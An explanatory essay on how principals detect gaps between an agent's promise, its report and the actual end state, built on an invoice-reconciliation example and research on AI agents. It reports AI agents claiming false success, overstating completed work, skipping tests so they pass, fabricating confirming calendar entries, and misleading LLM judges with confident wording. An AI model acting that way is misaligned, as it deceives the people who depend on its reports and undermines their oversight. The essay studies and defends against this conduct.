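# Detecting gaps between promised and actual outcomes of delegated actions

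## Promise, report and result: what can differ and when it shows

In delegation, one party has another carry out a task on its behalf and relies on the result. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. Homeowners delegate to plumbers, shareholders to company managers, and, more recently, programmers to AI systems that edit code on their instructions. People delegate because they lack the time or the skill to do the work themselves, and for the same reasons they seldom watch the agent at work.

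The agent may want something the principal does not, such as to finish early or charge more, and nearly always knows more than the principal about what happened. Sometimes the agent reports that the task is done when it is not, or when it was not done as agreed. This can happen because the agent lied, but a careful worker can also misunderstand an instruction or mistake one successful step for a finished job. In either case, the principal has to find the gap from evidence other than the agent's word.

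Software agents have made the report more important. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision. Developers often give such an agent a task, leave, and come back to a written report, which may be the only account they read before accepting the work.

### Six things to compare

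Take the owner of a company who suspects that last year's books contain mistakes. She asks an agent to get them in order before she files her tax return. The agent might be a bookkeeper or an AI system with access to her accounts; nothing in the example depends on which. The agent promises to check 1,000 invoices against the bank records and correct the errors, and a few days later reports "all 1,000 reconciled". (Reconciling an invoice means comparing the entry in the books with the money that moved through the bank, and settling any difference.)

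| Item | What it is | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the principal asked for | "Get the books in order before I file the tax return" |
| Promise | What the agent undertook to do, or what the principal could fairly expect once the agent accepted the task | Check 1,000 invoices against the bank records and correct the errors |
| Log | A record of the agent's actions that the agent did not compose | The accounting program's history of which invoices the agent opened and which entries it changed; the bank's record of which statements it downloaded |
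| Report | The agent's own account, after acting, of what it did and what resulted | "All 1,000 reconciled" |
| End state | How things stand when the agent stops, as an inspection would find them | The books and the bank records side by side, invoice by invoice |
| Later consequences | What follows from the work after delivery | A supplier's reminder about an unpaid bill, a query from the tax office, or nothing at all |

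The request and the promise can differ before any work starts. The owner wants books she can base a tax return on. The agent has promised something narrower, and could fully keep that promise while another forty invoices that nobody entered stay missing from the books.

The log and the report differ in who writes them, so notes that an AI agent writes about its own progress belong to the report, however technical they look. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how well AI agents report their progress during a task, concluded that such reports are useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone where trusted records from the running software give the same information.

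A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the end state shows it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines the term roughly this way for AI agents. An overclaim is a report of work that the log shows the agent did not do, whether or not the result is correct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) belongs to a line of research that checks reports against evidence of the work as well as the outcome. Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the agent skipped 300 invoices that happened to be correct and dealt properly with the rest. The owner's books are correct, but the agent's report that it checked all 1,000 is an overclaim. Or suppose the agent went through all 1,000 but saved the corrections to a copy of the books. The log contains every comparison the agent claimed to make, but the report is a false success because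 the errors remain in the books she will use.

The accuracy of a report is separate from the quality of the work, and Yang and colleagues found real cases where the two differed. One coding agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10. Another agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the project's main repository, while the pull request it was working on (a proposed change awaiting review) drew on the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not received the changes.

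An agent can also do the work and fail to say so. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied AI agents that move about and act on their surroundings. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report completion in 201 of them, and mostly went on navigating. An agent can also leave work unfinished and report it accurately. If an agent tells the owner "I finished 700 invoices; the bank statements for the last quarter are missing", the agent has not kept the promise, but the owner knows what has been done and what is missing.

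### Kinds of gap

What the agent delivers can differ from what the principal wanted in at least five ways. Most of the examples below come from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, found 4,367 that described a failure in delegated work, and sorted the failures into 23 categories.

- Not done. A mechanic charges for a part he never replaced. The example comes from Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey of the economics of expert services.
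- Partly done. A user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files without its update, although the agent had reported otherwise.
- Done differently. A user approved the agent's plan, and the agent then quietly did something else.
- Done with an unwanted side effect. An agent's reply included the names of actual customers and the times of their reservations.
- Done as promised but useless. A user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests so that the computer would skip them.

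The invoice task can go wrong in all these ways. The agent may never open the bank records, or may stop at invoice 700. It may compare the invoices with the order book, which is easier to search, instead of the bank records. While correcting every error, it may overwrite the payment dates that the owner needs for her tax return. Or it may do everything it promised but finish a week after her filing deadline.

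Coding agents seem to skip an action outright less often than they overstate what it achieved. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and that the agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 concerned whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In 235, the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after making real edits and running real tests. The most common type, with 110 claims, was a statement that something was complete when an identifiable part of it was missing. A principal who checks only whether the agent did anything would miss most of the failures in this sample. The sample leans towards gaps that a user could spot and an agent would admit, so it doesn't show how common well-hidden gaps are.

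The agent who reconciles the books a week too late has done every item on the list, but the result is useless. Whether that counts as a broken promise depends on what the owner could fairly expect from an agent who knew about the tax return. Mittal and colleagues measure failure against the user's expectations, so an agent can pass every formal test and still fail the person who delegated the task. Yang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to the report, under which a claim is at fault if the records contradict it or do not support it. The expectation standard covers more of what principals care about, but an agent can also fail it by not meeting a wish that nobody mentioned.

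### Two routes of discovery

An immediate contradiction is a conflict between the report and evidence already available when the agent delivers the work. In the to-do case, the user saw the reported total and asked how six items had become fourteen, and a directory listing answered the question. The owner of the invoices would find an immediate contradiction if, on the day of the report, she checked an invoice marked as paid in the books and found no such payment at the bank.

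A delayed consequence is an effect that reveals the gap only some time after delivery. Yang and colleagues describe a user who kept getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them, and reported that the tables would now exist before any other part of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after being challenged, and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment.

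Anyone could have found that fault from the start by reading the routine closely, or by running it once and listing the tables, since either would have shown the contradiction. How a gap comes to light therefore depends a good deal on where and when the principal looks. The database fault was exposed by a restart, which is a fairly minor consequence. An error in the owner's books might surface only when the tax office writes to her.

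Some gaps surface by neither route. An immediate contradiction is noticed only if somebody looks and understands what they see. Noticing a delayed consequence depends more on luck, because the gap has to have an effect, the effect has to reach the principal, and she has to connect it with the agent's work. Suppose the agent overlooks two errors in the company's books, a bill that was never paid and a bill that was paid twice. The unpaid supplier will send a reminder, but the one paid twice has little reason to write, so the owner will probably hear about only one of them even though the agent's oversight was the same. Skipping the 300 correct invoices will never cause trouble and leaves the end state right, so without a log she has no way to learn that the agent skipped them.

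Some evidence suggests that more serious gaps are harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate written scenarios of failure. Across the 23 categories, the more severe the users rated a failure, the harder they thought it would be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and they had never experienced many of the scenarios they were judging. Users who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. This may be because experience is reassuring, or because users who didn't notice a failure would say it had never happened to them.

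### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists made a similar classification decades ago, based on when a buyer can judge quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can assess by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, which they can assess only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a later paper by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. The standard examples are repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot tell whether the driver took the shortest route.

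Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that these cases are hard because the customer does not know what he needed. Afterwards he can observe only whether the problem is still there. If the car needed a small adjustment and the garage replaced the whole engine, the car runs and he notices no difference. Winand Emons likewise points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed because the old ones were faulty. Conversely, he warns that a toothache after a check-up does not prove the dentist neglected anything.

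The three classes correspond to the ways a shortfall is discovered. A shortfall in a search quality can produce an immediate contradiction, one in an experience quality produces a delayed consequence, and one in a credence quality may produce neither. A shopper can examine a coat before paying for it, but an owner cannot examine reconciled books before she hires someone to reconcile them, so for delegated work the relevant moment is when the principal accepts the result.

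Nelson later argued in *Advertising as Information* that advertising gives buyers direct information about search qualities. A report can similarly give the owner direct information about things she can check. "The file covers 1,000 invoices" is useful because she can count them, and an agent who knows that has little to gain by inventing the number. "I examined each one carefully" is much less useful because it is harder to check.

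As those two statements suggest, the classes apply to individual qualities of a piece of work, so one task can contain all three. For the invoice job, the owner can check on the day of delivery whether the file is complete and whether the amounts in the books match those at the bank. She will learn other things only by using the books, such as whether her tax adviser can prepare a return from them without finding gaps. She may never learn whether some of the agent's judgments were right. When a customer's payment fell 12 dollars short of the invoice, for example, the agent attributed the difference to a bank charge. That may be correct, but the owner lacks the training to tell, and no later event is likely to reveal a mistake.

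The boundaries depend on what the principal knows and what evidence she keeps. A patient with a medical education may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and an accountant in the owner's place would know how to check the 12 dollars. For everyone else, Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part proves that he replaced something, and a customer who can recognise the defect also learns whether the repair was necessary. But the customer has to ask before the mechanic throws the part away. Similarly, if the accounting program isn't keeping a log of changes, the owner of the invoices has to turn logging on before the agent opens the first one.

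## Writing down what will count as done

Nobody can recreate a change log once the work is done, and the same is true of a record of what the agent promised or of the books as they were before it started. The owner of the invoices has to compare the end state with the promise to find out whether the agent kept it, and with the original books to find out what the agent changed. If she recorded neither, she has only her memory and the agent's report, which is what she is trying to check.

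### Terms for the invoice job

"Get the books in order" is hard to test because two people could disagree about whether the books are in order. A stranger should be able to apply the condition to the finished work and get the same answer as the owner. She might write that each of the 1,000 invoices must carry the number of the bank payment that settled it, be marked unpaid, or appear on a list of exceptions with a reason. She might also require any difference of more than 5 dollars to go on the list, which would then include the customer's payment that fell 12 dollars short. She still couldn't tell whether a bank charge explains the difference, but she could see that the agent had flagged it and show the list to someone who can tell. Another condition could require every payment out of the account to have an invoice. That would catch bills that somebody paid but nobody entered, which checking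 the 1,000 invoices can't find. The terms also need a delivery date, say two weeks before she files her tax return.

Before the agent begins, she saves a dated copy of the books where the agent can't alter it. Suppose this copy shows that 900 invoices already agree with the bank records and 100 do not. If the log later shows changes to 400 invoices, the agent needs to explain why it changed at least 300 that already agreed. Without the copy, she couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected the books or they had been correct from the start. The copy also protects the agent, because if a wrong payment date turns up next year, she can check whether it was wrong before the agent began.

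An agent could meet all these conditions and still do damage elsewhere, for example by overwriting the payment dates. The owner can't foresee every kind of damage, so it is easier to list what the agent may change and forbid everything else. Here the agent may correct amounts and mark invoices as paid or unpaid, but may not change dates, delete entries, write to suppliers or move money. Comparing the saved copy with the finished books will reveal any forbidden edits, but not emails or bank transfers, so she would do better not to give the agent access to her mailbox or the power to make payments.

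She should also say in advance what evidence the agent must provide, such as the payment number for each invoice, the list of exceptions and the bank statements it used. The agent compiles this evidence, so it is still part of the agent's report, but she can look up a payment number in a minute. If she asks only afterwards, an agent that didn't record the numbers has to repeat the work or invent them.

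The last term is whether the agent promises a result or only proper effort. Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries call these obligations of result and obligations of means. A carrier who accepts a parcel normally has to deliver it, while a doctor normally owes careful treatment, not a cure. If the agent promised a result, a disappointed principal need only show that the result is missing. If it promised only effort, she has to show that the agent worked carelessly, not just that the result was bad. She therefore looks mainly at the end state when the agent promised a result, and mainly at the log when it promised effort.

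The invoice job involves both kinds of promise. The agent can promise to compare every invoice with the statements it has, since that depends only on its own work. It can't promise that the bank will supply a missing statement, but it can promise to ask for it twice, in writing, during the first week. If the owner accepts "best efforts" for the whole job, she will have to show that the agent didn't try hard enough, which is harder than showing that it left an invoice unchecked.

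### What people notice without a record

All this takes time, but experiments on choice blindness suggest that without it, the owner might not notice if she received something other than what she asked for. In these experiments, people fail to object when they receive an option they rejected.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 cases (13%), and in at most 26% when including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Participants who missed the swap gave explanations as confident and detailed as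 those for photographs they had chosen, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, took the experiment to a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so the experimenter could turn it over and serve the rejected kind. Shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps. These figures include people who said only that the sample seemed different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers missed at least half the swaps. Expecting to take the chosen product home as a gift didn't improve detection. The half of the shoppers who expected this detected fewer of the tea swaps than the others did (19.6% against 46.3%),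 with no difference for jam.

Other researchers have found similar rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants in Singapore objected immediately to 16.9% of 160 swaps. Three quarters of the participants had mentioned at least one swap by the time they had answered a general question about problems. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports detection rates of 34.4% for neutral faces and 17.8% for sad ones, including detections reported later.

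*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used material closer to delegated work. Fifty people compared pairs of answers written by AI systems, picked the better one, then justified their choice on a new page. In 200 cases that page showed the rejected answer instead, and participants objected in only 9% of them. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Wu used language models to sort the responses, and counted an objection only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had picked.

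All these studies rely on what participants report, and people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, therefore measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to when the choices were between colour photographs, but only 29% when they were between faces. Across both experiments, the researchers estimated that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they let pass. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

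The 65.5% may be too high because, as Grassi and colleagues acknowledge, people who see both pictures again can sometimes work out which one the experimenter swapped. Both experiments also ran on a computer, where a wrong picture looks like a technical fault, so participants may have different reasons for keeping quiet when someone hands them the wrong card. Still, the earlier studies probably counted many people as blind to the swap who had noticed it but didn't say so.

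How competent the other party looks seems to affect whether people speak up. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer failure during a face experiment. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting he lacked the skill. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the figures were 30% and 15%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

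These percentages don't apply directly to delegated tasks. The owner knows her business and has money at stake, whereas most of the participants were making trivial choices between unfamiliar things. But the participants had chosen only seconds earlier, and she described the job days ago. She also trusted the agent enough to hire it, and its report describes the work as what she ordered.

Two problems do seem to carry over. People may forget exactly what they asked for, or they may notice a difference and doubt themselves. A written promise should help with both. The owner can reread it, much as a written forecast protects people from believing later that they knew the outcome all along. She can also point to a sentence in it without accusing anyone.

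Telling her to stay alert would probably help less than a list of conditions, which gives her something specific to look for. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), people who were warned about possible errors spotted swaps sooner but not more often. Johansson and colleagues, quoted by Marchant and colleagues, had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if that had been their task, but they did not test this. None of the experiments with faces, jam and AI answers gave participants a written list.

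### Conditions met, purpose missed

An agent can meet the written conditions without achieving the purpose they stand for. Suppose the owner uses a program to check that every payment number in the books belongs to a real payment, to or from the right company, of at least the invoiced amount. A supplier billed her 450 dollars in March and again in April, and she paid only once. If the agent attaches that payment to both invoices, both invoices will pass the check. She could forbid the agent to use a payment number twice, but then correct work would fail whenever a customer settles two invoices with one transfer.

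The problem gets worse when the agent's reward depends on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent whose job has several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. If she pays for the measured parts, the agent has a reason to shift effort away from the rest. A fixed wage can therefore be better for her, even when she has a good, objective measure of output and the agent responds strongly to incentive pay.

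Suppose the owner pays 1 dollar for each invoice marked as reconciled. An agent who compares each invoice properly takes five minutes and earns 12 dollars an hour, while one who just marks it takes one minute and earns 60 dollars an hour. An hourly wage would remove the reward for haste, but it wouldn't reward care either. AI agents aren't paid, but a developer who trains them to pass tests, or chooses between them by their test scores, also rewards only what the tests measure.

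In software, we can see how far tests and purpose diverge, because developers routinely use automated tests, which run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares such tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took AI-written patches (small changes meant to fix a reported problem) for three open-source projects. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of programming tasks. Four of the projects' maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

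The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem at all.

METR also adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. It gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as full marks, so an AI system with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points.

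The gap is unlikely to be exactly the same size elsewhere. METR covered three projects, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual tools. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in the catalogue of AI tests kept by the research group Epoch AI, also labels the collection of tasks "Flawed". But the gap appeared in all three projects, and some patches that passed the tests did not do what they were meant to do, so passing the tests was not enough to show that the work was done.

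Replacing the tests with a person's verdict has a drawback too. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. A maintainer can see faults that no test covers, but another maintainer might decide differently. A principal who wants to rely on someone's judgement should therefore name that person in the terms, and keep testable conditions for everything that tests can check.

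### Gaps that begin with the request

The instructions may explain some of the gap that METR found. METR thinks that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR tried not to blame the agents for failing to do things nobody had asked them to do. It removed leftover debugging files by hand, because the agents had no instruction to delete them, and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests for a similar reason.

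The owner can make the same kind of omission. Suppose she wanted the agent to convert each euro invoice at the rate on the day of payment, but the agent used the average rate for the year. If the terms specified the daily rate, the agent broke its promise. If they didn't, but any competent bookkeeper would have known to use the daily rate, she could fairly expect it, and the agent is still at fault. If competent bookkeepers use either rate, the fault lies in the request, though a good agent would have asked which one she wanted.

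More detailed terms would prevent some of these disputes, but they take time to write, and the owner delegated the job partly because she was short of time. For 20 invoices, writing the terms could take longer than doing the work. Even for 1,000, she can't cover everything, and someone who has never converted an invoice may not know there is a choice of rates. A longer list can also do harm if the agent's pay depends on it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that the agent will give less attention to whatever she leaves off.

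One easy remedy is to have the agent write down how it understands the job before it starts, including any choices it plans to make for her. She can then correct the exchange rate in a minute. But an agent that drafts its own terms may favour ones that are easy to meet, so she should add at least one that comes from her purpose, for example that her tax adviser can prepare the return from the books without asking for anything more.

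## Checking the end state against the report

The owner of the invoices has her written terms and a saved copy of the original books. The agent reports: "All 1,000 invoices reconciled. I corrected 88 entries, put 12 invoices on the exceptions list, and asked the bank for the missing June statement." To look for an immediate contradiction, she splits the report into separate claims and checks each one against a source that the agent did not write.

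| Claim | Source the agent did not write | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 invoices are reconciled | Statements she gets from the bank herself | An invoice marked as paid in the books, with no such payment at the bank |
| The agent corrected 88 entries | Her saved copy, set beside the finished books | Only 60 entries differ |
| 12 invoices are exceptions | The bank statements again | A thirteenth invoice that doesn't match and isn't on the list |
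| The agent asked for the June statement | The bank's record of incoming messages | No such request |

Splitting the report into separate claims can expose a problem before she opens any records. If the June statement is missing, the agent had nothing to compare the June invoices with, so they should all be among the 12 exceptions. If she received 80 invoices in June, the first claim can't be right.

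The first three claims concern the end state. The fourth concerns something the agent did, which may have left no trace in the books, so she needs a log to check it. The first claim combines 1,000 claims, one for each invoice, and she will probably check only some of them.

### Choosing what to inspect

Agents leave behind files, entries and messages that look like independent evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent handling a travel reservation. It clicked through the website without taking the snapshots it needed to see the page, but reported that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real entries in Google Calendar, with flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed". A traveller who opened the calendar would find what the agent had reported, because the agent wrote both. To learn whether a booking exists,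 the traveller has to ask the airline or the hotel.

The inspection also has to cover every part of the claim. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent entering an invoice. A proper check confirms that the entry exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A check that only confirms the entry exists will pass work that is half done. Someone who knows the job has to write these conditions, since a computer can't work them out from the agent's command alone.

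Checking too early can make an accurate report look false. Some systems take time to display a change, so an owner who checks on the evening of delivery may see a discrepancy that is gone by morning. She should check again before accusing anyone.

### When a report overstates

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, express the comparison as two judgements, each of which is either 0 or 1. The first, φ_report, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task. The second, φ_exec, is 1 if the evidence of what the agent did supports the conclusion that it completed the task as required. The report overstates the work when

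φ_exec < φ_report,

which can happen only if the report claims completion (1) and the evidence does not support it (0). When the two values are equal, the report is faithful. That includes an agent that failed and admitted it, since both values are then 0.

Xu and colleagues apply the condition to a whole task. The owner would do better to apply it to each claim, using the end state as evidence. If she judged the whole job at once, "all 1,000 reconciled" would be equally wrong whether the agent had missed one invoice or 900.

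A value of 0 for the evidence doesn't prove that the work is wrong. Without the June statement, the owner can't confirm the June invoices, though they may all be correct. The agent's claim about them is unsupported, and it becomes a false success only if the end state shows that the work is incomplete. An overstated report also doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive the owner. Xu and colleagues treat overstatement only as a mismatch between report and evidence, which is all the comparison can establish.

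### The same evidence for opposite conclusions

Even when the owner checks the right source, she has to know what it means. In one test, a browser agent had to log in to a practice website. The site shows visitors a "Login" link and replaces it with a "Logout" link once they have logged in. The agent entered the username and password, clicked the button and correctly noted that the Logout link meant it had logged in. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. When the Login link reappeared, the agent reported that this link indicated a successful login.

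The agent described the page accurately but drew the wrong conclusion. The Login link was on the page before the agent started, and would still have been there if the agent had done nothing. A principal can judge an observation by comparing how likely she would be to see it if the task had succeeded and if it had failed. On this site, only visitors who haven't logged in see a Login link, so the link the agent cited as proof of success was strong evidence that the task had failed.

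The timing of the check also matters. The log contains a successful login, and a screenshot taken one step earlier would have shown the task complete, so a principal who checked either would have accepted the report. But by the time the agent stopped, it had undone its work by logging out. A different model on the same task saw the same Logout link and stopped without clicking it.

This problem could arise in the owner's books. If the accounting program shows no unpaid bills, the agent may have matched every bill with a payment, or it may have deleted the bills it couldn't match. Her saved copy will show which happened.

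Sometimes two observers disagree about what they see. *Done, But Not Sure* describes a test in which several AI models were shown the same view of a closed microwave and asked whether it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it was closed, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that it was open. The login case would have been easier to settle with a written condition, such as "the page must show a Logout link when the agent stops".

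### Finished work that the agent does not report

Failing to report finished work does less damage than falsely reporting success, but the principal may pay somebody to do the work again. *Done, But Not Sure* measures both errors by scoring the work and the report separately. The researchers placed AI agents in simulated houses and gave them 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object, opening a refrigerator or telling whether a lamp was on. The agents saw only the view from where they stood and got no signal that an action had worked. They had to end each task with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "closed", and a program compared the report with the simulator's record of the house.

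InternVL3.5-38B was an extreme case, failing to report about half of the goals it reached. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only 4 of 577. InternVL3.5-38B and Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in almost the same share of tasks (39.9% and 40.4%), but their scores fell to 17.4% and 37.1% when the researchers counted only tasks that also ended with a correct report.

An agent that reports success more readily will less often leave a finished task unreported, but it may make more false claims. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, seldom left a finished task unreported, but it falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 tasks. In 88% of those cases, it had made no measurable progress towards the goal.

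The researchers then tried telling the agents when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of tasks it completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points, while the share that ended without any report rose by 8.5 points. A principal who counts only false reports could therefore mistake an increase in missing reports for better work.

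The reverse error, failing to report a success, was much rarer in *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that write code to control robots. Three agents correctly claimed success in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 successful attempts. When they failed, they still claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of attempts. If the same holds for the invoice job, the owner should spend most of her checking time on the invoices the agent reports as finished.

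### How common false success is

Laksh Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in two large collections of recorded runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at one task). The first collection contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which eight AI models dealt with flights, shop orders and phone service. After each conversation, a program checked whether the database had reached the state the task required, and in 1,730 runs it had not.

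Advani searched the agents' closing messages to customers in those 1,730 runs for phrases that claim completion ("has been processed", "you're all set") and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A message with only the first kind counted as a false success, one with only the second as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Such a crude method could easily misread messages, but it agreed with a person's labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

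The second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agents wrote "success" or "fail" into a database when they finished, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Automated tests checked whether they had done the task. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict, it had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

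That percentage comes from a selected set of runs. Advani kept only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. He also dropped the runs in which an agent stopped without writing anything. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old. In the customer-service runs, which used newer models, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That last model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to write arguments that an action should have worked when it could have checked the result.

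These percentages are out of failed runs, but a principal who has just read "done" wants to know how often that report is false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The customer-service agents succeeded in 8,146 runs. If they reported success in all of them, then 616 of their 8,762 success reports were false, or about 7%. The two AppWorld designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries were false, or about 71%.

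False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone-service tasks. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change the records. In the phone-service tasks, the simulated customer could also operate the phone and see its state, so the customer could contradict the agent immediately if the phone still didn't work.

Agents may well make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, but Advani had only one set of tasks with this arrangement, and only 15 false successes in it. Repairing a phone connection also differs from refunding a ticket in many other ways. An unsolved problem may be more obvious, for example, or the agent may have clearer instructions for handing over a case it can't solve. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the result.

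Agents also make false claims when they could see the result themselves. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents operate robots, Claude Code and Codex claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of the runs they failed. They made most of these claims (69.7% and 92.1%) without looking at the scene again. An agent can carry out every movement correctly and still leave a cup in the wrong place, and telling agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

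### Leaving the check to a language model

Companies that run thousands of such agents can't have a person inspect every result. Many use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 of the customer-service runs, with five sets of instructions. One set had the judge go through a checklist, and another removed the agent's closing message. In a further test, three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agent had never seen.

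He scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score for likely failure than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The best score in any setting was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without access to the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message and 0.632 with the full task specification, so more information about the task did not solve the problem.

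Advani's explanation is that the judges trusted confident language. He examined three judges more closely, comparing only failed runs, all of which an accurate judge should have rated as incomplete. On a scale from 0 to 1, these judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent used phrases like "has been processed" than when it admitted failure.

He also reports that no judge scored above 0.54 on the AppWorld runs. That number is weaker evidence against judges, because all of those runs had failed and the test compared failures falsely reported as successes with failures the agent admitted. A judge that answered "not completed" for every run with equal confidence would have been right each time but still scored 0.5.

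Other results suggest that LLM judges do better with a specific question and direct evidence. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook. The judge had a criterion for this, checked the command that sent the email and found no attachment. The researchers thought their judge could generally spot such cases. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These percentages don't measure how often the judge would reject finished work, so they can't be compared directly with Advani's scores.

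### Simple text classifiers

Advani then tried a method that needs much less computation. He trained programs to recognise false successes from the words and word pairs in the record of a run, giving more weight to those that are rare in other records. Such a program doesn't understand the task, but it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

A company with limited staff may only have time to inspect the most suspicious runs. When the classifier flagged 10% of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best LLM judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes, which is close to the proportion in Advani's data, the classifier would flag 100 runs. About 50 of those would be false successes, and the classifier would miss about 20 others.

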